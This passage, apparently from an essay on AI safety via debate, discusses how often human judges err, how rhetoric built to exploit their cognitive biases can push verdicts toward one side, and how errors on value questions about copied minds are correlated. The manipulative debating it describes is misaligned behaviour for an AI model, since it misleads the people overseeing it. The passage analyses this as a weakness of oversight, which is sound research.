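| 60% | 68% | 98% |

People can be near the middle of this table even when a question has a right answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but about 42% of their answers were still wrong.

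Debaters can also push the errors in one direction. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric designed to exploit biases moved human judges 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it. If H would otherwise misjudge 45% of questions, a shift of that size would make most answers wrong, and asking more questions would then make the verdict worse.

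Errors about values are also unlikely to be independent. Someone could ask H whether a stored settler can be wronged, whether promises to her still bind the crew, and whether her daughter has lost anything if the crew deletes her. These are different questions, but an H who thinks of the settler as a file may get all three wrong.

Reasonable ways of reflecting disagree on some questions, such as how much a million exact copies of one settler should count, so it's unclear what an error would be. If an answer is wrong only when nearly all of them would reject it, H can't be wrong on these questions, and the process will accept whatever answer H gives. If the designers instead treat the disagreement as error, they may have to assume that H is wrong half the time, and hardly any argument could hold under that assumption.

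One participant in the exchange between Irving and Dai regarded this as a separate problem. This participant thought debate should help when a question has a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. On the same view, ethical questions have no such answer, so people have to work out what they want through moral deliberation, and making debate reliable wouldn't solve the problem of how to deliberate well.

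A debate could still help by warning people when they reach such a question. Irving hopes to design protocols that report uncertainty when the questions they put to H differ too much from the ones people normally answer. This would probably work if most debates about the star plan ended with questions about copied minds. But "How should we bring this batch of records up to standard?" looks like an ordinary hospital question, so H would answer it without being warned.
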